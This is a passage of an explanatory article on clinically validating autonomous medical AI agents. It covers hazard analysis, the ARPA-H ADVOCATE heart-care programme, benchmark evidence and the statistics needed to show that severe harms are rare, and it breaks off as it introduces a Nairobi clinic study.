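# Clinical validation of AI agents: rare harms, new patient populations and drift

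## What has to be shown before an AI agent treats patients

Clinical validation means gathering evidence that a medical product is fit for its intended use, which is the task, patients and setting for which its maker offers it. Makers of drugs and laboratory tests have done this for decades, and makers of software that reads medical images more recently. AI agents are newer. Here, an agent is an AI system that plans several steps, uses tools such as patient records or ordering systems, and acts, with or without a person approving each step. Most agents run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that often comes from another company. Agents already renew prescriptions in pilots in Utah, and the US government is funding the development of agents that would adjust heart medicines on their own.

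Engineers distinguish validation from verification, which is evidence that a system matches its specification. For example, a prescribing agent's specification might forbid renewing a certain drug when the patient's last kidney test is more than twelve months old. A tester can verify that the agent follows this rule by running it on 500 records with older tests and checking that it refuses every time. But twelve months may be too long for patients whose kidneys are failing, so an agent that passes every test could still harm them. Verification also covers less of an agent's behaviour than it does for ordinary software, because much of that behaviour comes from the foundation model, and nobody wrote a specification for most of what that model can do.

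### How an agent differs from a diagnostic classifier

Hospitals know medical AI mainly as classifiers. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses one, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in primary care, to illustrate autonomy within a fixed task. The software takes a photograph of the retina and returns one of a few possible answers. To validate it, researchers collect photographs and have eye specialists grade them. These grades serve as the reference standard, meaning the answers treated as correct. The researchers then count how often the software detects disease that is present and how often it raises a false alarm.

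Nothing so compact exists for agents, and people in the field disagree about which systems count as agents. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in late 2025 and found no shared definition of "agentic". Fan and colleagues list eight capabilities, including planning, memory, tool use and revision after feedback, but do not require a system to have all of them. For validation, the label matters less than a few practical differences.

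Patients can tell an AI agent anything, and can leave out the most important fact. Fan and colleagues report that language models often perform worse when they have to draw information out of a patient than when they receive a complete case description, as they do in most test questions.

An agent's work also runs through many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it while the final answer still reads fluently. If an encounter had seven steps and each independently went right 99% of the time, the whole encounter would go right only about 93% of the time (0.99 to the seventh power). This is a rough guide, because real steps are not independent and an agent may catch its own mistakes. Errors can also be more frequent than this calculation suggests. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite work on medical systems whose components rarely invented facts when tested alone, but did so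 at rates approaching 14% once joined in a pipeline.

An agent may handle the same request differently each time. It may check the laboratory results on one run and skip them on the next, so a single correct run is weak evidence that it is reliable. If the agent keeps memory between encounters, a wrong fact stored in one can reappear in the next.

Most importantly, an AI agent takes actions. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) points out that a transcription error in older software produces a flawed note, which a doctor may notice, whereas in an agent's workflow the same error can lead to a medication order before any clinician steps in. Software may be able to cancel the order within minutes, but that does not help if the patient has already swallowed the tablet. The paper concludes that evaluators have to judge sequences of actions and their consequences, whereas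 they could evaluate a prediction model by comparing its outputs with a reference standard.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a test of web-browsing agents that gives a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. A test of medical agents scored the same way would count a needless referral to a doctor and a lethal prescription as equal failures.

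### One prescription renewal, step by step

A hypothetical case shows where errors can enter. A 68-year-old woman asks an agent to renew lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. Since her last renewal, another clinic has started her on spironolactone. Both drugs raise potassium in the blood, and together they can raise it enough to disturb the heart's rhythm, especially in someone with weak kidneys. Her request and everything the agent does in response make up one encounter. The agent's trajectory is the sequence of questions, tool calls and actions within that encounter.

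| Step | What the agent does | How an error could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the request | Matches the patient, the drug and the dose | It opens the record of another patient with the same name, or picks an old dose |
| Question the patient | Asks about symptoms and other medicines | She mentions "a water pill" and the agent does not ask which one |
| Read the record | Retrieves the medication list and laboratory results | The other clinic's prescriptions are missing, and the last potassium test is 14 months old |
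| Check safety | Runs the drug through an interaction checker | The checker receives an incomplete list and returns no warning |
| Choose an action | Renews, declines or refers to a clinician | The agent treats a missing result as a normal one |
| Send the order | Transmits it to the pharmacy | A connection fails, the agent tries again, and the pharmacy receives two orders |
| Record and follow up | Writes a note and books a blood test | The note lists no interacting medicines, and the next encounter starts from that note |

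In this case the interaction checker works as specified on the list it receives, so verifying it would reveal no fault. Refusing is not a safe default either, because if the agent refuses too readily, some patients will run out of their tablets and a few of those may have strokes. Any injury comes days or weeks after the encounter, when the log is closed and looks orderly, so an evaluator who reads only logs will miss it.

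Heart failure leaves even less room for error, since doctors treat it with several drugs, raising the doses gradually while monitoring kidney function and blood pressure. Rahul Deo, a co-founder of Atman Health, says one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an irregular heartbeat (Hodson, 2026, *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*).

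### The claim that validation has to support

The safety claim behind a decision to let an agent treat patients fits in one sentence with four blanks:

*In population P, during period T, the harm rate is below p, with confidence c.*

The harm rate is the probability that an encounter leads to severe harm caused by the agent. Severe harm means death, lasting injury or an emergency that correct care would have avoided. For example, a study might conclude with 95% confidence that, among adults in one state who take a stable dose of a blood-pressure drug, fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters during the first half of 2027 lead to severe harm. Here, 95% confidence means that if researchers repeated the whole study many times, their calculated upper bound (the highest harm rate still compatible with their data) would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions.

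Whether a severe-harm rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters is good enough depends on the number of encounters. About 7.7 million Americans have heart failure, according to Hodson. If an agent dealt with each of them once a month, it would have about 92 million encounters a year. A rate just under 1 in 10,000 would then mean more than 9,000 severe harms a year, while a rate of 1 in a million would mean about 92.

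A regulator's choice of p also has to take into account the standard of care the agent would replace. In major patient registries, according to Hodson, only about 1% of eligible heart-failure patients were on target doses of at least three of the four main drug classes. Such undertreatment also harms patients, so an agent with a measurable harm rate could still leave them better off. The four-part claim doesn't cover benefit, so a regulator needs evidence of that as well. How the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should weigh such evidence is unsettled. In a 2026 discussion paper, the agency considers assessing an agent's competence much as medicine assesses a clinician's.

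The usual validation methods address different parts of the safety claim. Developers list an agent's possible behaviours and test each one to try to make their tests resemble what will happen in population P. The number of cases they observe without harm determines how small the harm rate p can be at a given confidence level c. Before a hospital in another region can rely on the result, someone has to show that it transfers to a new P. Monitoring after release addresses the period T, since the agent, its foundation model and the patients can all change after the study. Doing one of these well is not enough to support the whole claim.

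### The ADVOCATE programme

American cardiology will soon face the largest of these questions in practice. In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a research funder within the US health department, opened a programme called ADVOCATE. It aims to produce the first agent with FDA authorisation to provide specialist heart care around the clock. ARPA-H expects the agent to write and modify prescriptions, support diagnoses and recommend when a human should step in.

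The case for autonomy is that cardiologists are scarce. Nearly half of US counties have none, and ARPA-H reasons in its call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), that the more autonomous an agent is, the more it can achieve at scale. In its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, ARPA-H tells applicants that "more automation is preferred". A clinician would "prescribe" the agent to a patient, and the agent would then manage and change prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure, heart failure and atrial fibrillation. Health systems are to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. Otherwise, ARPA-H wants to move away from having a clinician approve each output, and plans a second, supervisory agent to decide which actions may proceed and which need human review.

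Hughes (2026) reported ARPA-H's awards on September 11 in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*. According to ARPA-H, the programme will cost $62.7 million over four years. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will each build a patient-facing agent for heart failure, and Stanford University will build the supervisory agent. Duke University and the health system Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in clinics and hospitals. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will be the independent evaluator.

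The call for proposals sets out a timetable of 39 months:

- **Months 1 to 12.** Teams build prototypes, and from month 9 the evaluator tests them on synthetic patients. The targets include a serious error rate below 5% and appropriate triage in more than 85% of cases.
- **Months 13 to 24.** From month 21 the evaluator compares the agents with cardiologists, using real or simulated patients. The serious error rate must now be below 3% and appropriate triage above 95%. Applications for FDA authorisation are due within 24 months of the award.
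- **Months 25 to 39.** Health systems assign patients at random to the agent or to usual care, and count hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and other serious adverse events.

ARPA-H can drop teams at months 12 and 24. Counting from the September 2026 awards, the applications would be due around September 2028 and the randomised studies would end around December 2029.

Many serious errors injure nobody, because a pharmacist catches them or the patient is lucky, so a serious error rate of 3% implies a much lower rate of harm. If the evaluator counts errors per encounter, and one serious error in a hundred causes severe harm, then 3% means three severe harms per 10,000 encounters. The application for authorisation is due before the large randomised comparison begins, so it will have to rest mostly on simulated patients and smaller studies. Atman Health, for one, plans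 a single-centre study in "shadow mode", where the agent makes recommendations and nobody acts on them. Such a study can show what the agent would have done but not how that would have affected patients. ARPA-H acknowledges on its programme page, *ADVOCATE*, that there is currently no clear way to ensure that clinical agents work safely and effectively at scale.

### What researchers have tested so far

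ADVOCATE has little published evidence to build on. *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, by Bedi, Liu and colleagues, covers 519 studies of language models in health care that appeared between January 2022 and February 2024. JAMA published it in 2025 as *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*. Only 5% of the studies, about 26, used data from real patient care. The most common task, at 44.5%, was showing medical knowledge, for instance by answering licensing-exam questions. Accuracy was the main measure in 95.4% of the studies. Only one study (0.2%), apparently one on preventing kidney stones, tested writing prescriptions.

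Those figures are old for this field, and they describe language models in general, few of which took actions. Models have improved enormously since early 2024, but evaluation has improved less evenly. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a later review of 187 studies, reports that 24.1% used real patient data and another 25.7% described their data too vaguely to classify.

Xu and colleagues searched the literature and company announcements up to October 2025 and graded the evidence for 29 AI agents on a four-step scale. E0 means no peer-reviewed evaluation, E1 an early test by observation or simulation, E2 a prospective study of effects on clinical work, and E3 a randomised or similarly strong trial with outcomes that matter to patients. Twenty agents were graded E0, nine E1 and none higher. Some of the E1 grades rest on vendors' own claims, and many of the agents handle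 scheduling, billing or research, where a mistake is usually easier to undo than a wrong prescription.

Fan and colleagues ran a much larger search, up to July 2026, and provisionally included 557 agent studies. They too found mostly public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels, and they describe prospective tests and controlled comparisons with current practice as uncommon. Studies over time are rarer still. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis in which 83% of agent evaluations measured technical correctness and 5% looked at behaviour over a longer period, so there is very little evidence to fill in the blank for T.

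Clinical experience could in principle fill some of these gaps, but in the same interviews, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that the systems sold as autonomous work under near-total human oversight. Any harm rate a hospital observes under those conditions reflects both the agent and its supervising clinician, so it may be a poor estimate of the agent's harm rate once the clinician no longer approves each step.

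## Why a list of behaviours cannot cover what an agent may do

Developers of conventional medical software usually show that a program is safe by listing what it should do and testing each item. Once every item has passed, they treat the program as covered. For an AI agent, the list could always be extended, and passing any one test proves less.

### How testers cover conventional software

Software validation starts with requirements. The FDA's guidance on medical device software, *General Principles of Software Validation*, asks developers to document every input, output and function, and to define what counts as an error. The agency considers validation impossible without documented requirements, because a tester has to know the right result before running the test.

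Testers cannot try every input, so they divide inputs into classes that they expect the program to process in the same way. The *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) from ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, calls this equivalence partitioning. If one member of a class reveals a fault, any other member should reveal it too, so one test per class is enough. Coverage is the number of classes tested divided by the number identified.

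The twelve-month rule for kidney tests from the earlier example, written as ordinary code, has perhaps four classes of input: a recent test, an old test, no test on record, and a test dated in the future because of a typing error. Four test cases give 100% coverage, and a careful tester adds a few just either side of the twelve-month limit, where programmers often make mistakes. The tester can reasonably generalise from these few cases to thousands of patients because the code only compares two dates. The patient's tone cannot affect the comparison, and the tester can confirm that by reading the code.

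Even for conventional software, 100% coverage includes only the classes that somebody thought of. The FDA warns that partitioning into these classes does not ensure that testers identify all the most appropriate challenges, and that a test run without errors may have been superficial.

### Requirements that nobody can finish writing

With an agent, the difficulty starts when developers write the requirements. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems. They argue that developers cannot fully specify goals such as "escalate appropriately" as inputs and outputs, because such goals are partial and depend on context. In the lisinopril case, a developer might require the agent to refer the patient to a clinician "when necessary". That requirement has to cover a patient who mentions dizziness in passing, a daughter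 writing on her mother's behalf, and a potassium result that is normal but rising. The developer can write a rule for each, but the next hundred patients will bring situations that the rules don't cover.

Asking clinicians helps to find requirements that designers have missed, and the University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* recommends interviews and simulations for this. Its examples for an autonomous infusion pump include a manual override and alerts that do not overload staff, but someone still has to decide how many alerts are too many.

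Mirto and colleagues point to two further difficulties. Agents use tools through plain-language descriptions, which serve as contracts without being formally specified, and a supplier can change a tool's meaning without notice. Agents with memory also behave differently depending on what happened earlier. A complete list of inputs would therefore have to include the agent's possible memories and every version of its tools.

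### Counting the combinations

Suppose an agent may renew any of 190 drugs, must consider twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient (such as diabetes, pregnancy and weak kidneys), and takes ten steps per encounter with five options at each.

| What the tester would list | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of drugs | 190 × 189 ÷ 2 | 17,955 |
| Triples of drugs | 190 × 189 × 188 ÷ 6 | 1,125,180 |
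| Patient profiles | 2 to the 20th power | 1,048,576 |
| Trajectories | 5 to the 10th power | 9,765,625 |

The rows also multiply. Pairing every two-drug combination with every patient profile gives about 18.8 billion cases. At one simulated encounter per second, one copy of the agent would need almost 600 years to run them all. A thousand copies would need about seven months, but someone would still have to establish the correct action for each case.

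Ten steps is a low estimate. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 test tasks built from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Agents have 14 tools and need an average of 27 tool calls per task. Choosing one of 14 tools at each of 27 calls allows about 9 × 10³⁰ sequences, not counting the different drugs and doses the agent could enter.

Most of these sequences are absurd, and many of the patient profiles differ in ways that do not matter for a given drug. Testers of conventional software also face large numbers of combinations, which they reduce by deleting impossible ones and merging those in which a condition makes no difference. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper also accepts that testing every input may be unreasonable. Testers could group a million profiles into a few dozen classes, provided that the agent treats the members of each class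 alike.

### Similar patients, different answers

A language model has no line of code that makes tone irrelevant to a referral. It processes the whole text, and any part of the text can influence the result. Researchers therefore have to measure whether two similar requests receive the same treatment, and several groups did so in 2026.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and five language models whether patients could manage at home, should be seen in person, or needed a test or referral. The researchers then changed the patient's gender in the cases or made the language more emotional or more hesitant. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. When the patient's language was more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points.

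A rewrite might change the clinical content of a case as well as its tone, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. On these cases, the physicians' average accuracy changed by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. MedGemma-27B, the least accurate model on the original cases, lost only 1.3, so a more accurate model is not necessarily more stable. Newer models may be more stable than these old ones, but a developer would have to show that for each new model.

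The way a patient phrases a question can also affect the answer. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) compares answers to 6,614 pairs of questions, one phrased positively and the other negatively, across eight models. The phrasing influenced the models' conclusions about the evidence even though they received the same expert-selected documents for both versions.

The order in which an agent receives facts can also change the outcome, and in a conversation that order is largely up to the patient. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) shuffled the early evidence in diagnostic cases, which changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of final outcomes, depending on the model. Some of these changes occurred because models settled on a diagnosis before seeing all the evidence. But even among pairs of runs where the model saw all the shuffled evidence both times, 6.2% to 20.6% ended differently, excluding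 one model that usually stopped early.

More recent general-purpose models show similar effects with images. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the slices in a type of MRI scan, without altering the images themselves, changed GPT-5.4's diagnosis in 14.4% of cases and Gemini-2.5-Pro's in 21.1%. A tester who put both orders in one equivalence class would have been wrong in about one case in seven even with GPT-5.4.

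### The same patient, run again

Equivalence partitioning also assumes that an agent that passes a test once will pass it again. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Same Patient, Different Order* by giving agents 50 record-system tasks five times each with nothing changed. At a common setting for randomness, an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, the differences included a clinical detail such as a dose or the substance to be measured.

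Much of this variation did not show in the benchmark's score. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark scored every run as a failure, although the agent had done materially different things. Both models in the study were small and compressed to run on a hospital's own computers, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

Stronger agents vary as well. In PhysicianBench, the best agent, based on GPT-5.5, succeeded on 46% of tasks in a single attempt but on only 28% in all three of three attempts. If it had the same independent 46% chance on every task, it would have succeeded all three times on about 10%. It therefore seems to do some tasks reliably and others by luck, and a tester cannot tell which are which from a single run. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about patient records. The average score moved by no more than about a point, but any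 two runs received the same score on only 80% to 92% of the individual questions, so the answer for a particular patient can change even when the average is stable.

An agent that mishandles a particular case on one run in twenty will pass a single test of that case 95% of the time and five in a row 77% of the time. Developers can reduce the randomness. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that their models became exactly reproducible at the lowest setting, though they also cite work in which models configured that way still varied. Even a perfectly reproducible agent can respond differently when the same request is paraphrased.

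### Testing combinations of conditions

Defenders of systematic testing can fairly reply to the enormous counts above that most faults need only a few conditions to coincide. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors trigger most software failures and that nearly all failures involve six or fewer. Failures in medical device software involved one to four factors, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*.

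Testers can exploit this with a covering array, a small set of tests in which every combination of a few factors appears at least once. Covering every pair is called pairwise testing. For twenty yes-or-no patient conditions, eight well-chosen profiles include every pair of conditions in all four combinations (both present, both absent, or either one alone), whereas testing every possible profile would take 1,048,576. Pairs would not be enough for the lisinopril case, where the danger is greatest when lisinopril, spironolactone and weak kidneys occur together, but covering every triple of the twenty conditions still takes fewer than 100 profiles.

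Such a test set guarantees that the agent has met every listed combination up to the chosen size at least once, but not that it would handle the same combination correctly in another patient, with different wording, or on another run. NIST's rule also comes from conventional programs, where particular values trigger a fault in a particular piece of code.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tested how well this approach works on models that answer questions about pictures. They degraded the picture, the question or both, and ran all 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. With two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that survived each degradation on its own failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations failed, so the failures were easy to miss. When testing was limited to 25 further tests per question, pairwise arrays found 53% to 57% of the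 vulnerable questions, while a test order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

The models were small and the pictures were not medical, so the percentages do not transfer to clinics. The comparison still suggests that a developer with a limited budget may learn more from the past failures of similar agents than from covering all pairs evenly.

### Analysing hazards instead of inputs

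Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and record how each part could fail, and the consequences, severity and likelihood of each failure. The table of errors in the lisinopril renewal is the start of such an analysis. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), a review of 113 publications, proposes FMEA for clinical agents and sorts their failures into seven categories: reasoning, invented facts, misuse of tools, memory, clinicians' over-reliance, attacks or unfamiliar inputs, and bias. A team can use these categories to decide where to look, but "reasoning failure" covers an unlimited number of mistakes, so testers cannot check them all.

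FMEA is weakest when every part works and the harm comes from how the parts interact. In the lisinopril case, the interaction checker works correctly, but on an incomplete list. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addresses such cases. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA assumes most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

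Analysts using STPA name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and examine each control action for ways in which it could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six. Applied to the renewal order for lisinopril, it might give:

| How the control action goes wrong | Example |
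|---|---|
| Absent | The agent declines without a referral and the patient runs out of tablets |
| Incorrect | The agent orders twice the intended dose |
| Mistimed | The agent sends the order before an urgent potassium result arrives |
| Wrong sequence | The agent renews first and checks interactions afterwards |
| Prolonged | Repeat orders continue after a doctor has stopped the drug |
| Stopped early | The agent cancels the remaining refills because of one missed appointment |

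Listing an agent's possible actions is attractive because an agent with a fixed set of tools can do only so many kinds of thing to patients, even though patients can write anything. The list is therefore finite, though it may be long. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that lead to a loss. Language models can help fill in the checklist. Each entry gives the developer a constraint to enforce or monitor, such as "no renewal while a potassium result is pending".

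Advice is harder to list than other control actions because "sends a message" is one action, but the message can say anything, including telling a patient to skip a dose or ignore a symptom. The results of STPA also depend on the diagram. If the diagram omits another clinic that prescribes spironolactone, the analysis may miss it. Neither STPA nor FMEA measures how often the agent will act unsafely. Mirto and colleagues conclude that FMEA remains useful for specific tool calls and hand-offs, but that no classical method alone turns assurances about components into a claim about whole trajectories.

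### Scenario catalogues

Catalogues of realistic scenarios test an agent's whole sequence of actions. In *VITAL*, a validation framework for agents in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional validation relies too much on predefined scripts. They want testers to examine repeated runs, adversarial scenarios and the range of paths an agent might plausibly take. PhysicianBench does this in part. Its 100 tasks span 21 specialties and contain 670 checkpoints, so a grader can see whether an agent retrieved the right result, interpreted it correctly and placed the right order.

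A catalogue also depends on how closely its simulated hospital matches a real one. The benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues used returns a success message for an order without carrying it out. When the researchers sent such orders to the record server themselves, it rejected those addressed to one of the destinations the agents had chosen. An agent can therefore finish a scenario with a success message for a blood test order that no laboratory would receive.

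Catalogues will improve with better simulation and more tasks. But ISTQB defines coverage as a proportion of the classes identified, so the figure will still leave out any classes that nobody identified, which are the ones a hospital wants to know about.

### Estimating what the list has missed

Statistics offers a partial answer. The mathematician Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good developed it further. Ecologists use it to judge how many species they have yet to find, and *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing. The Good-Turing estimate is:

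*chance that the next case is of a type not yet seen ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ cases seen*

Suppose a hospital sorts 1,000 consecutive encounters into types and finds that 12 types occurred exactly once. The estimated probability that the next encounter will be of a type not yet seen is 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%. This is because an encounter picked at random from the 1,000 can stand in for the next one, and its type is missing from the other 999 only if it is one of the 12 that occurred once.

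For an agent with 92 million encounters a year, as in the heart-failure example, 1.2% would mean about 1.1 million encounters of types missing from the list. The estimate is uncertain, because a different sample of 1,000 encounters might easily contain 6 or 18 types seen only once, which would give 0.6% or 1.8%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops alternative estimators and compares their errors with those of Good-Turing.

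The calculation assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same stream as future cases. Consecutive encounters may come close to this, although they are less independent if one patient returns ten times. A catalogue written by experts does not meet the assumption, because the experts decided how often each type would appear and could bring the estimate to zero by including every type twice. The result also does not hold for another hospital, or after the patients or the agent have changed.

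The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If the hospital sorts encounters only by drug, it will soon have seen nearly every type, but if it sorts them by exact wording, almost every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied a related measure to 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, and estimated that about 95% of admissions fell into types with fewer than five examples. The figure is high partly because the sample is very small, but finer sorting would raise it further. Since the experiments above show that wording and order can matter, it is hard to say which level of detail is right for an agent.

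An unseen type is not necessarily dangerous, because the agent may handle it well. The agent may also fail on a type it has met a hundred times. Good-Turing can still bound errors if the hospital counts each kind of error as a separate type. If no error has appeared, the chance that the next encounter brings the first one is at most the chance that it brings any new type. In the example, this bound would be about 1.2%, which is 120 times too high to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

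### Where lists remain useful

A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If an agent renews lisinopril for a pregnant patient even once in a simulation, the developer learns that it can make an error that could injure a fetus. A list of known dangers is a good way to reject unsafe agents early and cheaply, particularly if testers run each item many times and in many wordings. When an agent injures someone or nearly does, developers should add the case to the list so they can check every later version against it.

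Lists are also sufficient for the parts of the system that are ordinary software. Mirto and colleagues recommend conventional tests for components with stable inputs and outputs and for the interfaces between them. These include the interaction checker, the dose limits and the connection to the pharmacy. A list can cover more of the agent's behaviour if developers move more of it into such components, which is one argument for restricting agents by design.

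For behaviours not on the list, the FDA's software guidance describes statistical testing, in which testers generate many random cases that follow the expected pattern of use. This can uncover rare conditions that neither designers nor testers anticipated. The agency treats ordinary tests as a prerequisite, so an agent would have to pass the tests for its listed behaviours before statistical testing begins.

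## How many cases it takes to show that a harm is rare

When testers draw encounters at random from the intended use, they can use the number of severe harms they see to put an upper bound on the harm rate, even if they don't know beforehand which situations are dangerous. But to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a severe harm, and several common features of clinical studies raise that number.

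### The rule of three

Suppose an agent causes severe harm with probability p in each encounter, and encounters are independent. The chance that n encounters in a row pass without severe harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the agent causes severe harm in 1 encounter in 100, that chance is still 37% after 100 encounters, so 100 encounters without severe harm are only weak evidence that the rate is lower. The chance falls just below 5% after 299 encounters, so testers who see no severe harm in 299 encounters can reject a rate of 1 in 100 or more with 95% confidence.

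The upper bound is the value of p at which the chance equals 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so:

*upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for more than 30 cases. At exactly 30, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, and the full equation gives 9.5%.

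| Harm rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Time at 100 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 82 years |

Raising the confidence level to 99% requires more cases, because the numerator becomes 4.6 instead of 3. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 46,000 encounters with no harm. The usual approximate formula for a margin of error doesn't work here, because it gives a margin of zero when there are no harms. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that researchers cannot use such approximations when they have seen no adverse events, and that many studies then report no interval.

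Under the rule, a study long enough to test a limit on an agent's harm rate will injure three patients on average if the true rate is exactly at that limit, whether the limit is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Simulated encounters injure nobody, but someone must judge whether a real patient would have come to harm. The encounters must also reflect the intended use, so the rule does not apply directly to a test set in which developers have deliberately made rare situations common.

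### When harms do occur

A study of 30,000 encounters may well include a severe harm, even if the agent is very safe. The upper bound then rises, and testers find the new numerator by asking which expected number of harms, λ, would produce k or fewer only 5% of the time:

*e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λᵏ/k!) = 0.05*

With k = 0 this gives 3.0 again. The table shows the next few values. Its last column gives the chance that an agent whose true harm rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would pass a study of that size.

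| Severe harms allowed | Numerator | Encounters needed for 1 in 10,000 | Chance that the safer agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 29,956 | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 | about 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 | about 63,000 | 97% |
| 3 | 7.8 | about 77,500 | 99% |

A very good agent therefore fails the smallest study about a quarter of the time. A developer who is confident in an agent has a reason to pay for a longer study that the agent can pass even if a few harms occur.

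Testers have to choose the row before they start. Suppose a developer plans for 29,956 encounters without harm, sees one harm, and extends the study to 47,400 in the hope of seeing no more. The extension gives an agent whose true harm rate is exactly at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

### Comparing the agent with clinicians

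A regulator may care less about a fixed limit than about whether the agent is safer than the care it replaces. That takes two groups of patients, and usually many more encounters. The standard formula for the size of each group, with 5% two-sided significance and 80% power, is:

*n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Power is the chance that a study detects a real difference. If clinicians cause severe harm in 2 of 1,000 encounters and the agent in 1 of 1,000, the formula gives about 23,500 encounters per group, or 47,000 in all. At rates of 2 and 1 in 10,000 it gives about 235,000 per group, because harms are ten times scarcer and the study needs roughly the same number of them. A smaller improvement takes many more encounters to detect, about 353,000 per group if the agent lowers a rate of 1 in 1,000 by a fifth.

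A regulator could settle for evidence that the agent isn't much worse than clinicians, which statisticians call non-inferiority. If the agent and the clinicians both cause harm in 1 of 1,000 encounters, about 15,700 encounters per group would usually be enough to rule out that the agent doubles the rate. If they both cause harm in 1 of 10,000, it would take about 157,000 per group.

These calculations assume that researchers know which harms the care caused. Randomised trials often avoid this judgement by counting every death and hospital admission in both groups, including those nobody could have prevented. The size they need then depends on how often these events happen anyway. If 1% of encounters are followed by a hospital admission without the agent, and the agent adds 1 in 10,000, a trial would need about 15.6 million encounters per group to detect the increase from 1.00% to 1.01%. The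 randomised studies planned in ADVOCATE will count admissions and deaths among people with heart disease, who have many of both. Such studies can show whether the agent noticeably changes patients' overall outcomes, but they could easily miss a rare, severe error.

### What two large studies in Nairobi could detect

Some of the best evidence on language models in live care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, but the clinician makes every decision.

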